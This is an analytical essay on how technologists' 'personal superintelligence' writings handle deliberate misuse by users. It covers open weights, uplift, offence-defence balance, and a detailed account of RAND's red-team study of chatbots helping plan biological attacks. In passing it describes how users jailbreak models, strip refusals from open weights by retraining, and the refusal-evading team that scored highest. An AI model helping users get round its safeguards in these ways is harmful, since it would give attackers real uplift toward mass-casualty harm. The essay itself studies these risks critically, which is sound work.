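# How personal superintelligence manifestos treat misuse by their own users

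## What the manifestos promise and what misuse by their own users means

Personal superintelligence is Meta's 2025 term for an AI far more capable than people that each person would have and direct towards their own goals. Several leading technologists had promised something like it before Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, named it. The common idea is an expert assistant that would tutor, program and advise, work for the person using it, and be cheap enough for anyone to have.

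"Everyone" includes people who want to do harm. Swindlers, stalkers and people who hope to start an epidemic would have the assistant too, and if it faithfully pursued its users' goals, it would pursue theirs. Writers on AI call this problem misuse. Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei all discuss it, some at length and some in a sentence or two, in six texts published between June 2023 and January 2026. They disagree about what should prevent misuse and whether anything beyond existing safeguards is needed.

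### The six texts

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, called it a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. In the essay, Andreessen promises every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and every person an AI assistant that is also a coach, mentor and therapist.

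LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke to TIME on 26 January 2024 in an interview published in February. He predicted AI assistants "who will be with us at all times" and defended Meta's practice of giving its models away. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also defended that practice in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". The letter set him against OpenAI and Google, as The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) explained that week.

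Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI. Zuckerberg's second text, the Meta memo *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), offers everyone a personal superintelligence. He contrasts this with rivals who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the dangers of AI, including what follows when everyone has "a superintelligent genius in their pocket". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this essay a sequel to the 2024 one.

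The words "manifesto" and "personal" fit some of these texts better than others. LeCun's text is an interview that TIME condensed and edited. He was answering a journalist's questions, so a gap in his argument is less significant than it would be in an essay he had planned. "Machines of Loving Grace" is mainly about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system in data centres that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies of it, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most of the essay concerns what those copies could do for medicine, poor countries and democracy. Only one passage describes an AI in everyone's pocket, and the user Amodei has in mind there is a dissident under a dictatorship.

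These writers also had AI of very different strength in mind. Andreessen wrote when, by his account, anyone could use state-of-the-art AI for free through Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. LeCun told TIME that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are not a path to human-level intelligence. By July 2025 Zuckerberg thought superintelligence was "now in sight", and six months later Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. A safeguard that is good enough against a criminal with a 2023 chatbot may be useless if the same criminal has an AI that can do the work of an expert virologist, so each writer's confidence about malicious users should be considered alongside how capable he expects their AI to be.

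### Misuse, and AI with aims of its own

Misuse occurs when a malicious user, meaning a person or group with ordinary access to an AI system, deliberately uses it to harm others and the AI does what that user asks. This definition excludes accidents, such as a home chemist who follows bad advice and gasses himself. It also excludes harm from an AI that acts on its own aims.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei separates the two dangers with a thought experiment in which a national security adviser has to assess a country of 50 million geniuses that appears around 2027. The adviser would first want to know what the country wants and whether it is hostile, which Amodei classes under "autonomy risks". If the country has no ambitions and follows instructions, like a nation of mercenaries, the worry is who hires them. Small employers, meaning terrorists and lone individuals, might use the geniuses to destroy,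 while larger ones, such as a dictator or a rogue company, might use them to take power.

If engineers learned to build an AI that always obeyed its user, they would eliminate the danger of a rogue AI but make AI more useful to malicious users. Protecting against misuse requires that the AI sometimes disobey its user or that someone else be able to intervene.

Andreessen and LeCun both dismiss the idea that AI will go rogue, but their reason makes malicious users harder to dismiss. Andreessen writes in the a16z essay that AI is code people own and control, and that the idea that it will decide to kill us is a "category error". LeCun holds that AI systems will be subservient to us because we set their goals. If they are right, an AI has only the restraint its makers build in, and what it does depends on who sets its goals. TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what happens when a human with an urge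 to dominate gives that goal to the machine. Andreessen considers five common fears about AI and accepts only one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

States are awkward to classify because a government that rents an AI from a foreign company is a user like any other, while one that trains its own is a developer and isn't bound by the safeguards companies put on their products. Andreessen lists hostile governments alongside criminals and terrorists, and Amodei's 2024 essay focuses on autocracies far more than on individuals, so this distinction comes up again wherever an author proposes a remedy.

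### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's options for dealing with a malicious user depend first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so every request and answer passes through equipment the developer controls. This gives the developer several chances to intervene.

The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. Amodei concedes that users can jailbreak any model, meaning they can talk it out of its refusals, so Anthropic has added a classifier for biological weapons, a separate program that checks the model's output and blocks anything dangerous. On some of Anthropic's models, these classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. The developer can also watch for patterns of abuse across many conversations, close accounts, and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. A banned user can still return under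 another name, and a patient one can break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, but the developer can keep trying to stop them.

Open weights remove most of these chances. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work. A developer that releases them publishes a file that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. The manifestos usually call this "open source", a term borrowed from ordinary software, though the weights are what matter for misuse.

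Once a user runs the model on his own machine, the developer can't see his requests and has no account to close. He can leave out the classifier, which is a separate program. The refusals are in the weights, but he can alter them with a little more training on examples in which the model complies. A licence may forbid all this, and that will deter a company with a legal department. The developer can delete the file from its own site, but existing copies will still work. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a year later, the developer can warn people and build a safer successor, but the old version will still be available. So a developer that plans to release weights has to settle every restriction beforehand, by choosing what the model learns, testing it, or holding it back.

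There are serious arguments for openness, and some of them rest on the same facts. A company that can watch for a poisoner can also watch everybody else. In the TIME interview, LeCun's main reason for open models is that assistants will mediate everything people read and learn, and nobody should depend on one closed system for that. The dissident in Amodei's 2024 essay needs an AI that her government is "powerless to block or censor", but such an AI would also serve people with worse aims.

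The word "personal" doesn't specify who controls the hardware. A superintelligence in a pair of glasses could run on the company's servers or on hardware that the wearer controls. An honest user would notice little difference, but it would matter a great deal to a dishonest one.

### Uplift

Whether misuse is worth worrying about depends on the AI's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine. An AI that repeats a harmful recipe anyone can find in a library is unpleasant but provides almost no uplift.

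In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that the AI systems of the time made biological weapons no easier to produce, because the systems had learned from public data. He cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Two years later, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements indicated that models gave substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The two statements are compatible because they concern different generations of models, and LeCun himself said that future systems were "a different story".

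A ratio like Amodei's measures uplift, which is how much AI improves the chances of someone already trying to carry out an attack, but not how many more people would try, which is much harder to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding with a search engine. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. An AI that triples everyone's chances raises this to 0.3. If ten times as many people also try because the attack is easier, the expected number becomes 1,000 × 0.003 = 3. That is thirty times the original figure, although the uplift for each person is still only threefold.

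### Two assumptions about defence

Much of the optimism in these texts comes from the idea that malicious users will be outnumbered by other people who also have powerful assistants. This idea has a weaker and a stronger version.

Symmetric defence is the assumption that the same AI, available to attackers and defenders alike, protects at least as well as it harms. For example, a swindler might use his AI assistant to write to a pensioner, posing as her bank, while her assistant, which runs on the same model, reads her mail and flags the message as fake. The assumption holds if defenders win such contests at least as often as attackers do. Andreessen's a16z essay argues along these lines that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in bad hands also make it powerful in good ones.

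A defensive lead is the stronger condition that defenders have better AI than attackers, or more of it. For example, a bank that checks card payments for fraud might use a newer model than any thief can get, or it might run the same model on every payment while the thief can run it for only a few hours. LeCun relies on a defensive lead when he tells TIME that "smarter, good AIs" will take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. The police comparison fits a lead because we don't usually expect police to make do with the same resources as burglars.

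Equal tools may not be enough where attack is easier than defence. A householder has to remember every window because a burglar needs only one open. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop him. This balance can differ between fields, so symmetric defence might work against fraudulent letters but fail against viruses. A defensive lead has a different weakness because somebody has to maintain it. If a developer publishes the weights of the world's best model, attackers have it the same day, and any remaining lead must come from defenders having more computers or being better organised.

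### Four questions for each text

A malicious user may be a thief, a terrorist cell, a lone man with a grievance or a government, and a remedy that works against one often fails against another. The threat of prison, for instance, does little to deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

To stop a user from misusing his AI, an author may rely on the criminal law, on refusals and monitoring by the developer, on other people's AI, or on large institutions. Some of these act before the harm and some only after it, and the developer can monitor use only if the model is hosted.

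The author may assume that defence will keep pace with attack, count on defence staying ahead, or doubt both. If he counts on a lead, he also needs to explain where it comes from and who keeps it.

In his memo for Meta, Zuckerberg promises to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He thereby concedes that Meta might withhold something, but he doesn't say what would lead it to do so. Restrictions can apply to what users may ask, which weights a developer publishes, or which countries may buy the chips, and an author who is strict about one may be relaxed about the others.

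## Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World": existing laws and defensive AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen promises every person an AI. A child's AI tutor would give her "the machine version of infinite love". Scientists, artists, engineers and doctors would each have an AI collaborator as well as a personal assistant, and so would anyone who leads other people, from chief executives to athletic coaches. Andreessen also expects AI to reduce deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer mistakes under pressure.

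Andreessen describes the AI tutor and assistant as "infinitely helpful" and doesn't say what they would do when someone wants help with a crime. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, saw much the same gap in its passage on war. Jacobs wrote that armies often kill large numbers of people because they want to, and that lack of information has little to do with it. A better adviser would make such an army deadlier.

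Andreessen wrote with politicians in mind. He told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). This may be why his answer on misuse begins by arguing against banning AI.

### The fifth risk

Andreessen accepts only one of the five common fears about AI that he discusses, which is misuse. He rejects the fears that AI will kill us, ruin society, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality. He writes that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks other tools share this problem, since people have used fire both to cook food and to burn one another.

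Some people want governments to ban AI before anyone misuses it, but Andreessen replies that a ban is impossible. He says that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to get because it is "math and code". Anyone can learn to build it from thousands of free courses, books and videos, and good open source versions appear every day. To stop its spread, a world government would have to monitor every computer and seize GPUs, the chips that run AI. He argues that oppression on that scale would leave no society worth protecting.

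Andreessen proposes to address misuse by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. The law already forbids hacking into the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, creating a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act. He knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is still legal, and if someone finds one, "we ban that use". He wants the authorities to prevent these crimes where possible and prosecute the rest. He argues that AI can help with prevention because the capabilities criminals might use are also useful to the people whose job is to prevent harm. He concludes that the world would be much safer than it is today if all the effort now spent trying to ban AI went into defence.

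### Whether anyone can control the spread

Andreessen is right that nobody can withdraw the published mathematics behind AI. Nor can anyone recall a model once its weights are public. But a person who wants to use a powerful AI also needs either the chips to train a model or access to one that somebody else has trained, and both can be scarce.

"Why AI Will Save the World" describes AI as "like air", but a few weeks later Andreessen described a "massive worldwide shortage of AI chips" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He joked that a hostile baby AI desperate to take over the world would try to order chips from Nvidia and learn that they were sold out.

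Andreessen's own examples of AI that everyone already has, Bing and Bard, also fit his argument poorly. Both were hosted models, so Microsoft and Google could refuse a request or close an account without the totalitarian enforcement he warns about. Many measures fall between a worldwide ban and unrestricted spread, such as refusing some requests, testing a model before release, or keeping its weights private. Andreessen argues against the ban but doesn't address these milder measures. Whether a new model spreads everywhere, as he says AI will, depends largely on whether its developer publishes it.

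In the interview, Thompson asked whether Andreessen's support for open source conflicts with his wish to beat China. Andreessen replied that he assumes Chinese spies have penetrated all the American labs and get "basically nightly updates of everything anyway". They might have people on the staff or pay a contract cleaner to plug in a USB stick. If he is right, keeping model weights secret deprives honest users of them and gains nothing against China.

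Andreessen's best argument for openness where hostile governments are concerned is that China can already get American models, for example through agents among OpenAI's cleaners. The argument doesn't apply to the criminals and terrorists on his list, who have no such agents. It also means that if China has every American model by the next morning, Western defenders can gain an advantage only by using AI faster and more widely, as the essay urges.

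### What the criminal law can do

The threat of punishment deters someone from a crime roughly when *p* × *S* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability of conviction he expects, *S* is how large a loss he considers the penalty to be, and *G* is what he would gain from the crime. For example, if he sees a one in five chance of a penalty as bad as losing $500,000, his expected loss is $100,000, which should deter him from a $50,000 fraud.

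If the same man works from a country that won't extradite him, *p* is close to zero, and so is his expected loss. AI may lower *p* further by helping him write in other languages or pose as someone else. For an attacker who expects to die, *S* is close to zero because nobody can imprison him afterwards. Harsher laws don't help much in either case because the expected loss stays near zero.

Besides deterring crime, criminal law lets police arrest people for conspiring, buying forbidden materials or making threats, often long before an attack. This works best when a plot needs several people, because any of them may talk. An AI assistant that supplies expert knowledge reduces the need for accomplices, which gives police fewer chances to hear of the plot.

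How well existing laws protect people also depends on whether the damage can be repaired. If a thief empties a bank account, the police may recover the money and the bank can compensate the customer. A conviction for starting an epidemic would come after the deaths. Andreessen lists bank theft and bioweapons together because both are crimes, but the law can do far more for the bank's customers than for the victims of an epidemic.

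Misuses that the law does not yet cover pose a related difficulty. Andreessen proposes banning each one once someone has identified it, which protects later victims but not earlier ones. A ban may be enough when harms occur one at a time, but 404 Media, a technology news site, observed that people can use image generators to make non-consensual pornography with unprecedented speed.

The crimes Andreessen lists also concern only the person who commits them. A law against making a bioweapon doesn't settle whether an AI company's assistant may explain the steps to someone who wants to make one, or whether the company should test for that ability before it publishes the model's weights.

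### Defensive AI

Andreessen gives one worked example of a technical defence. To counter fake people and fake videos, he proposes systems in which people use cryptographic signatures to verify themselves and real content. He links to articles about Worldcoin, a project that lets people prove online that they are human, and about using blockchains against deepfakes.

To sign a video, a publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a key that only the publisher has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the publisher signed this exact file. If somebody alters a single frame, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

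A valid signature shows who vouches for a video, but that person may be lying. A missing signature is only weak evidence that a video is fake until honest people sign nearly everything they make. The check also protects only people who carry it out. A pensioner who gets a call in what sounds like her grandson's voice would have to know to ask for proof.

Even so, signatures are a good defence, because forging one without the key is vastly harder than checking one. That advantage comes from cryptography and would exist without AI, so the example doesn't support Andreessen's principle that the same capabilities help attackers and defenders. Defenders do well here because they chose a technology that favours them. He gives no comparable example for biology, saying only that we should put AI to work in "biological defense".

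By this principle, both sides gain from AI, but how much each gains depends on the contest between them. Suppose a company's software has ten flaws. The company searches first and repairs the flaws it finds, and then a thief searches for the rest. Both use the same AI, which finds any given flaw with probability *q*, independently each time. The thief can exploit a particular flaw if the company missed it and he finds it, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). His chance of finding at least one way in is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

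| Share of flaws the shared AI finds (*q*) | Thief's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 61% |
| 50% | about 94% |
| 99% | about 9% |

In every row, the thief and the company have the same AI, and that AI is better than the one in the row before. The first improvement helps the thief and the second helps the company. The numbers are invented, and the example favors the company by assuming that it searches first and repairs everything at once. But it shows why it isn't enough to say that the good guys will have the same tools, since defenders might do very well with a mature AI after doing very badly with the ones that came before it.

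Jacobs asked who would build the defences, given how strongly Andreessen opposes government interference. The plan at the end of Andreessen's essay partly answers this by proposing that governments "working in partnership with the private sector" use AI in each area of risk to "maximize society's defensive capabilities". Andreessen therefore wants government to build and buy defences, but he names no agency, budget or order of priority.

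The rest of the plan removes restrictions. "Why AI Will Save the World" argues that large companies and startups should both build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", without government protection from competitors. It also argues that open source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers", and that America and its allies should use their combined resources to dominate AI worldwide, including inside China.

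None of these freedoms depends on whether the defences work. A company would be free to publish a model that could help someone make a virus before any government has built a defence against it. Andreessen predicts a safer world if the effort people now spend trying to ban AI goes into defence instead. But his plan includes no way to redirect that effort, and by his own account much of it comes from ethicists, activists and risk researchers, who can't easily switch to designing vaccines.

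### The assistant's own refusal

An assistant could also decline to help with a crime. Andreessen doesn't include this among his remedies, and his discussion of a different fear, that harmful AI output will ruin society, suggests why.

In the a16z essay, Andreessen concedes that any platform that carries or generates speech will have "some restrictions", because no country allows absolutely everything and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thinks such restrictions always grow. Once a framework exists for removing even "egregiously terrible content", he argues, government agencies and pressure groups demand that it cover more of what they dislike. He says he saw this happen to social media firsthand, and he calls the slippery slope "an inevitability". He expects the stakes to be higher with AI because it will probably become the "control layer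 for everything in the world".

Andreessen's examples in this passage are hate speech and misinformation. Someone who asks for help growing a dangerous virus isn't expressing an opinion, so Andreessen could consistently want an assistant to refuse that request, though he never says he does. And if the slippery slope is as inevitable as he claims, refusing to help with viruses would also lead to broader restrictions.

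Andreessen's own legal remedy could lead to the same slippery slope. When legislators ban one bad use, pressure groups can ask them to ban another, so he needs a reason to trust legislators to stop where AI developers can't. He might say that legislators debate in public and that courts can strike down their laws, while a company can change its assistant's rules overnight. His complaint that a "small and isolated coterie" decides what AI may say is close to this argument. But the argument supports narrow, public refusal rules and doesn't show that assistants should have none.

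In the interview with Stratechery, Andreessen said that anyone could have a moral argument with GPT, Bard or Bing, and that the models were "really good at moral reasoning". He was answering the fear that a superintelligent AI would set out to conquer the world without any moral reflection. But an assistant that can reason about a moral dilemma can probably also recognise that its user is planning a poisoning, which it needs to do in order to refuse. Without refusals, each of his defences has to work after the assistant has already helped.

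### Patel, Wright and Buterin

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, replied in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI" (2023) that Andreessen underestimated what AI could become: "something that is potentially more powerful than any human". He also observed that the people who built the Chernobyl power plant didn't want it to melt down, so a lack of bad intentions doesn't guarantee safety.

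Patel's Chernobyl comparison is about accidents and loss of control, but his point about power also applies to misuse. Andreessen compares AI to fire, rocks, word processors and Photoshop. Courts and police have coped with criminals who use Photoshop, but they might not be able to stop one whose AI assistant is more capable than anyone they could hire.

One of Patel's readers defended Andreessen by arguing that terrorists could already find out how to build the worst weapons, and that AI would do more to prevent attacks than to enable them. This claim of low uplift was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 count against it.

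Andreessen's best answer to Patel is the method he described to Stratechery, in which engineers build a technology, test it, learn its risks and then work out "containment methods". He said people will use technology for "all kinds of bad things" and we deal with those "as they emerge". He thinks humanity has an excellent record of doing this. The precautionary principle would hold a technology back until someone shows it to be safe. He argues that we would be far worse off if our ancestors had applied it to fire, the wheel, gunpowder and microchips.

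Andreessen's method of trial and error has worked well where early failures were small enough to learn from. Banks, for example, see thousands of fraud attempts and adjust. The method works badly if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. It also requires engineers to be able to change the product after they discover a problem. It therefore suits hosted models best, but Andreessen's plan exempts open source from all regulation.

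Andreessen also demands a testable hypothesis from people who fear AI, which is a fair challenge to some predictions of rogue superintelligence. Claims about misuse are easier to test, since researchers can give volunteers a task with and without an AI and compare how many succeed.

In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, the journalist Robert Wright (2024) criticizes Andreessen for dismissing the fear of outsourcing on the grounds that the world had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before. People had feared that American workers would lose their jobs to workers in poorer countries, and a worldwide total can't show that they were wrong. Wright says most economists agree that outsourcing did hurt many American workers.

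Wright was writing about jobs, but the claim that AI will make the world "much safer" has a similar problem. AI could save many lives in a typical year by curing diseases and preventing accidents, while also making a rare and terrible attack more likely. An improvement in average safety would do little to reassure people worried about such an attack.

Wright wants governments to coordinate to stop AI from developing too fast. Andreessen's warning about totalitarian control doesn't really answer him, since slowing the few companies that train the largest models is much easier than policing every computer. Andreessen's better answer is that delay also causes deaths. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). 404 Media read the manifesto as calling AI regulation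 a form of murder. The strength of this argument depends on what a particular rule delays. A rule that held up a cancer drug would cause deaths, while one that kept a virology model off the internet but let hospitals continue using it might cause very few.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. He wrote "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay, in response to Andreessen's October manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, summarised the essay in its newsletter as arguing that technology is often very good for humanity but AI could be an exception, and that people should build technologies that protect them and should avoid giving governments control of AI.

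Buterin calls his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the aim as finding technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence. Andreessen expects defenders to benefit as AI spreads, whereas Buterin thinks they may lose and that people should therefore choose which technologies to speed up.

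In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) argues that people who want decentralised AI but pay too little attention to defence may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear. However, they have no answer to a world in which attack is easier. In such a world there is always a danger of catastrophe, or of someone seizing power by offering protection. This is a serious problem for Andreessen, who rejects controls on AI because he fears tyranny. A frightened public might accept a tyrant after an attack that better defences would have stopped.

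Andreessen can fairly reply that he too asked for "major efforts" on cyberdefence and biological defence, several months before Buterin's essay. He can also say that nobody can speed up only the defensive uses of a general AI, because a model that finds flaws for a company to repair will also find them for a thief. That is a good objection to sorting AI models into defensive and offensive ones, but it has less force against sorting other technologies this way. An air filter that removes viruses from a school doesn't help someone who wants to spread them, and a government can pay for the filters before a developer releases a riskier model.

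Buterin's optimism shares a weak point with Andreessen's. He writes that one version of our technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as happened with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. Those problems grew over years, which gave people time to respond, but an engineered epidemic could spread in weeks.

### Regulating use and leaving development alone

Andreessen's legal proposals amount to having governments punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. His main argument is an analogy with Prohibition in the United States, when "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society and "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally. He thinks the campaign for AI regulation has the same two groups, and that its bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who want rules that only they can afford to follow.

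Andreessen also thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and he says those banks are now much larger. This is a good reason to look closely at who would benefit from an AI law. Jacobs answered that Andreessen also gets richer as AI succeeds. We can't tell from either man's motives, or the companies', whether a particular restriction would stop a poisoner, and Andreessen himself says it isn't sufficient to "impugn their motives".

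The line between use and development is clear enough for a bank robbery, but less clear when a developer publishes a model's weights. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, courts can punish him for that use. But publishing the weights was part of development, so under Andreessen's rule the law would not cover that decision, even though it was the last point at which anyone could have kept the model from him.

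On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2026, Andreessen still expected AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly good, despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. He argued that people should understand AI less as a replacement for workers than as a "universal layer of cognitive augmentation", according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

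A month earlier, in a conversation summarised in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he had argued that AI would change the world more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because eight billion people and their institutions are messy. He may well be right about institutions, but most of the defenders in his 2023 essay are institutions, so they too would be slow to adopt AI. A hospital that wants AI to protect its network has to find the money, choose a supplier and train its staff, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

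## LeCun's claim that good AI will stay ahead of bad AI

Yann LeCun expects defenders to have better AI than attackers, whereas Andreessen expects them to do well with the same AI. When TIME asked LeCun in January 2024 about people who would misuse open models, he said the good guys need to stay ahead, and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He later repeated the phrase and predicted that bad AIs would face "smarter, good AIs taking them down". The slogan "good AI beats bad AI" paraphrases these remarks.

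The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, had suggested that if attacking is easier than defending, giving everyone a powerful tool could be very dangerous, and asked why LeCun was sure this wouldn't happen. Perrigo wrote in his newsletter that he was agnostic about AI wiping out humanity but thought even stupid AIs could be dangerous if people used them badly.

LeCun thought that current AI systems give a would-be poisoner no information that isn't already on Google. For future systems, he preferred that society open them as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and the bad guys "always trail behind", rather than try to keep them secret and hope that bad people never get them.

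Neither half of this answer addresses the asymmetry. If current models don't help attackers, there is nothing yet to defend against. LeCun predicts that defenders will be ahead with future models, but they could still lose if attacking is easy enough.

### The RAND study

LeCun's evidence about current models was a new RAND report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack. Their four scenarios involved a doomsday cult that wants a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing for a conventional war.

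Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work and the security experts judged whether the group could carry out the operation. Mouton and colleagues measured viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, √(biology × operations), because an attack needs both. For example, one team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of about 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

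| What the teams could use | Average viability | Difference from internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and chatbot A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either chatbot | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these values is close. No team produced a plan the experts considered satisfactory.

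LeCun therefore reported the main finding correctly, but twelve teams are too few to reveal a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could detect a change of about one point in viability, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points. A chatbot that raised the average plan's viability score from 3.5 to 4.2 could easily have gone undetected.

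The people on a team seem to have mattered more than the chatbot. Two extra teams with relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology scored 2.12 and 1.25, despite having chatbots. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals, had the highest score, 5.24. But fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's success mainly to diligent reading of published research.

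The study gives less support to open models than LeCun's use of it suggests. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams complained about this. Its safeguards may partly explain why it didn't help, and users can remove such safeguards from a model whose weights they have. Mouton and colleagues didn't test a model without safeguards or one retrained for the purpose. But chatbot B was more willing to discuss an attack, and its teams still scored no higher than those with only the internet. Mouton and colleagues suggest that checking its answers may have slowed these teams down, but they didn't have enough evidence to be sure. So refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the models of 2023 do seem to have been weak at this task.

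The teams also only had to plan an attack, which is easier than carrying one out. LeCun emphasized this difference on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said a team of 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for building a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen engines before one worked. He thinks biological and chemical weapons are similar, because they require practical skill that a language model can't supply.

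This is a good objection to the idea that a written recipe is enough, but it is weaker against an AI that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, as an experienced colleague would. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were assessing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o and the two models in the RAND study, and later trials have tested some of the newer ones.

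LeCun went too far when he told Fridman that nobody, "not even countries", had used bioweapons, and that they held back because they couldn't protect their own people. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, 36 of which used biological weapons. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero, which supports LeCun's view that such attacks are hard. But fear of harming one's own side won't restrain a cult that wants a global catastrophe.

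Mouton and colleagues didn't know whether planning an attack was just beyond the models' abilities or far beyond them, and they wrote that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk". LeCun seems to agree that the finding may not hold for future systems, so his case for opening those systems can't rely on the RAND study.

### How openness is supposed to produce a lead

LeCun hasn't set out his argument about future systems step by step, but his remarks suggest something like this:

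1. AI improves faster when developers publish their models.
2. People who would use AI for defence outnumber malicious users and have more money, chips and skill.
3. Defenders therefore gain more from the faster progress, and they will have better AI than attackers, or more of it.
4. Defenders who have better AI, or more of it, can stop the attacks.

LeCun's conclusion requires defenders to have better AI than attackers, since good AIs can't be "smarter" than bad ones if everyone has the same AI. But he doesn't always say a lead is necessary. On the podcast, he imagined a Russian AI that tries to turn Americans against each other and has to get past each American's assistant first. The assistant would treat the propaganda like spam, and would only need to be "at least as smart" as the Russian AI to do so.

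Equal AI might well be enough against propaganda, because the assistant reads the message before its owner does, so the propagandist has to get past an AI as good as his own. A virus doesn't have to pass through anyone's assistant, so for biology LeCun's argument requires the defenders to have better AI.

Publishing models probably speeds up progress. LeCun told Fridman that people had downloaded Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, millions of times, and that thousands had suggested improvements. But faster progress alone doesn't put anyone ahead. Suppose AI improves by *g* points a year on some test and attackers' AI is *L* years behind the defenders'. The defenders' lead is then *g* × *L* points. Openness may increase *g*, but it also tends to reduce *L*.

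For example, if closed models improve by 10 points a year and attackers are a year behind, the defenders' lead is 10 points. If openness raises the pace to 15 points a year, the lead shrinks unless attackers are at least eight months behind. If attackers download the best model on the same day as everyone else, *L* is zero and the defenders have no lead in quality, however fast AI improves.

LeCun suggested one way to keep *L* above zero in his written evidence to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). He wrote that by publishing current tools, American developers could improve their models faster than adversaries could get and build on them. By the time a rival had learned to use a published model, its maker would have a better one in the lab.

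This could keep Meta ahead of its rivals, but hospitals have to defend themselves, and they get the published model on the same day as the criminals who want to attack them. Meta could share its lead by giving hospitals its next model early, but that would mean withholding the model from everyone else for a while.

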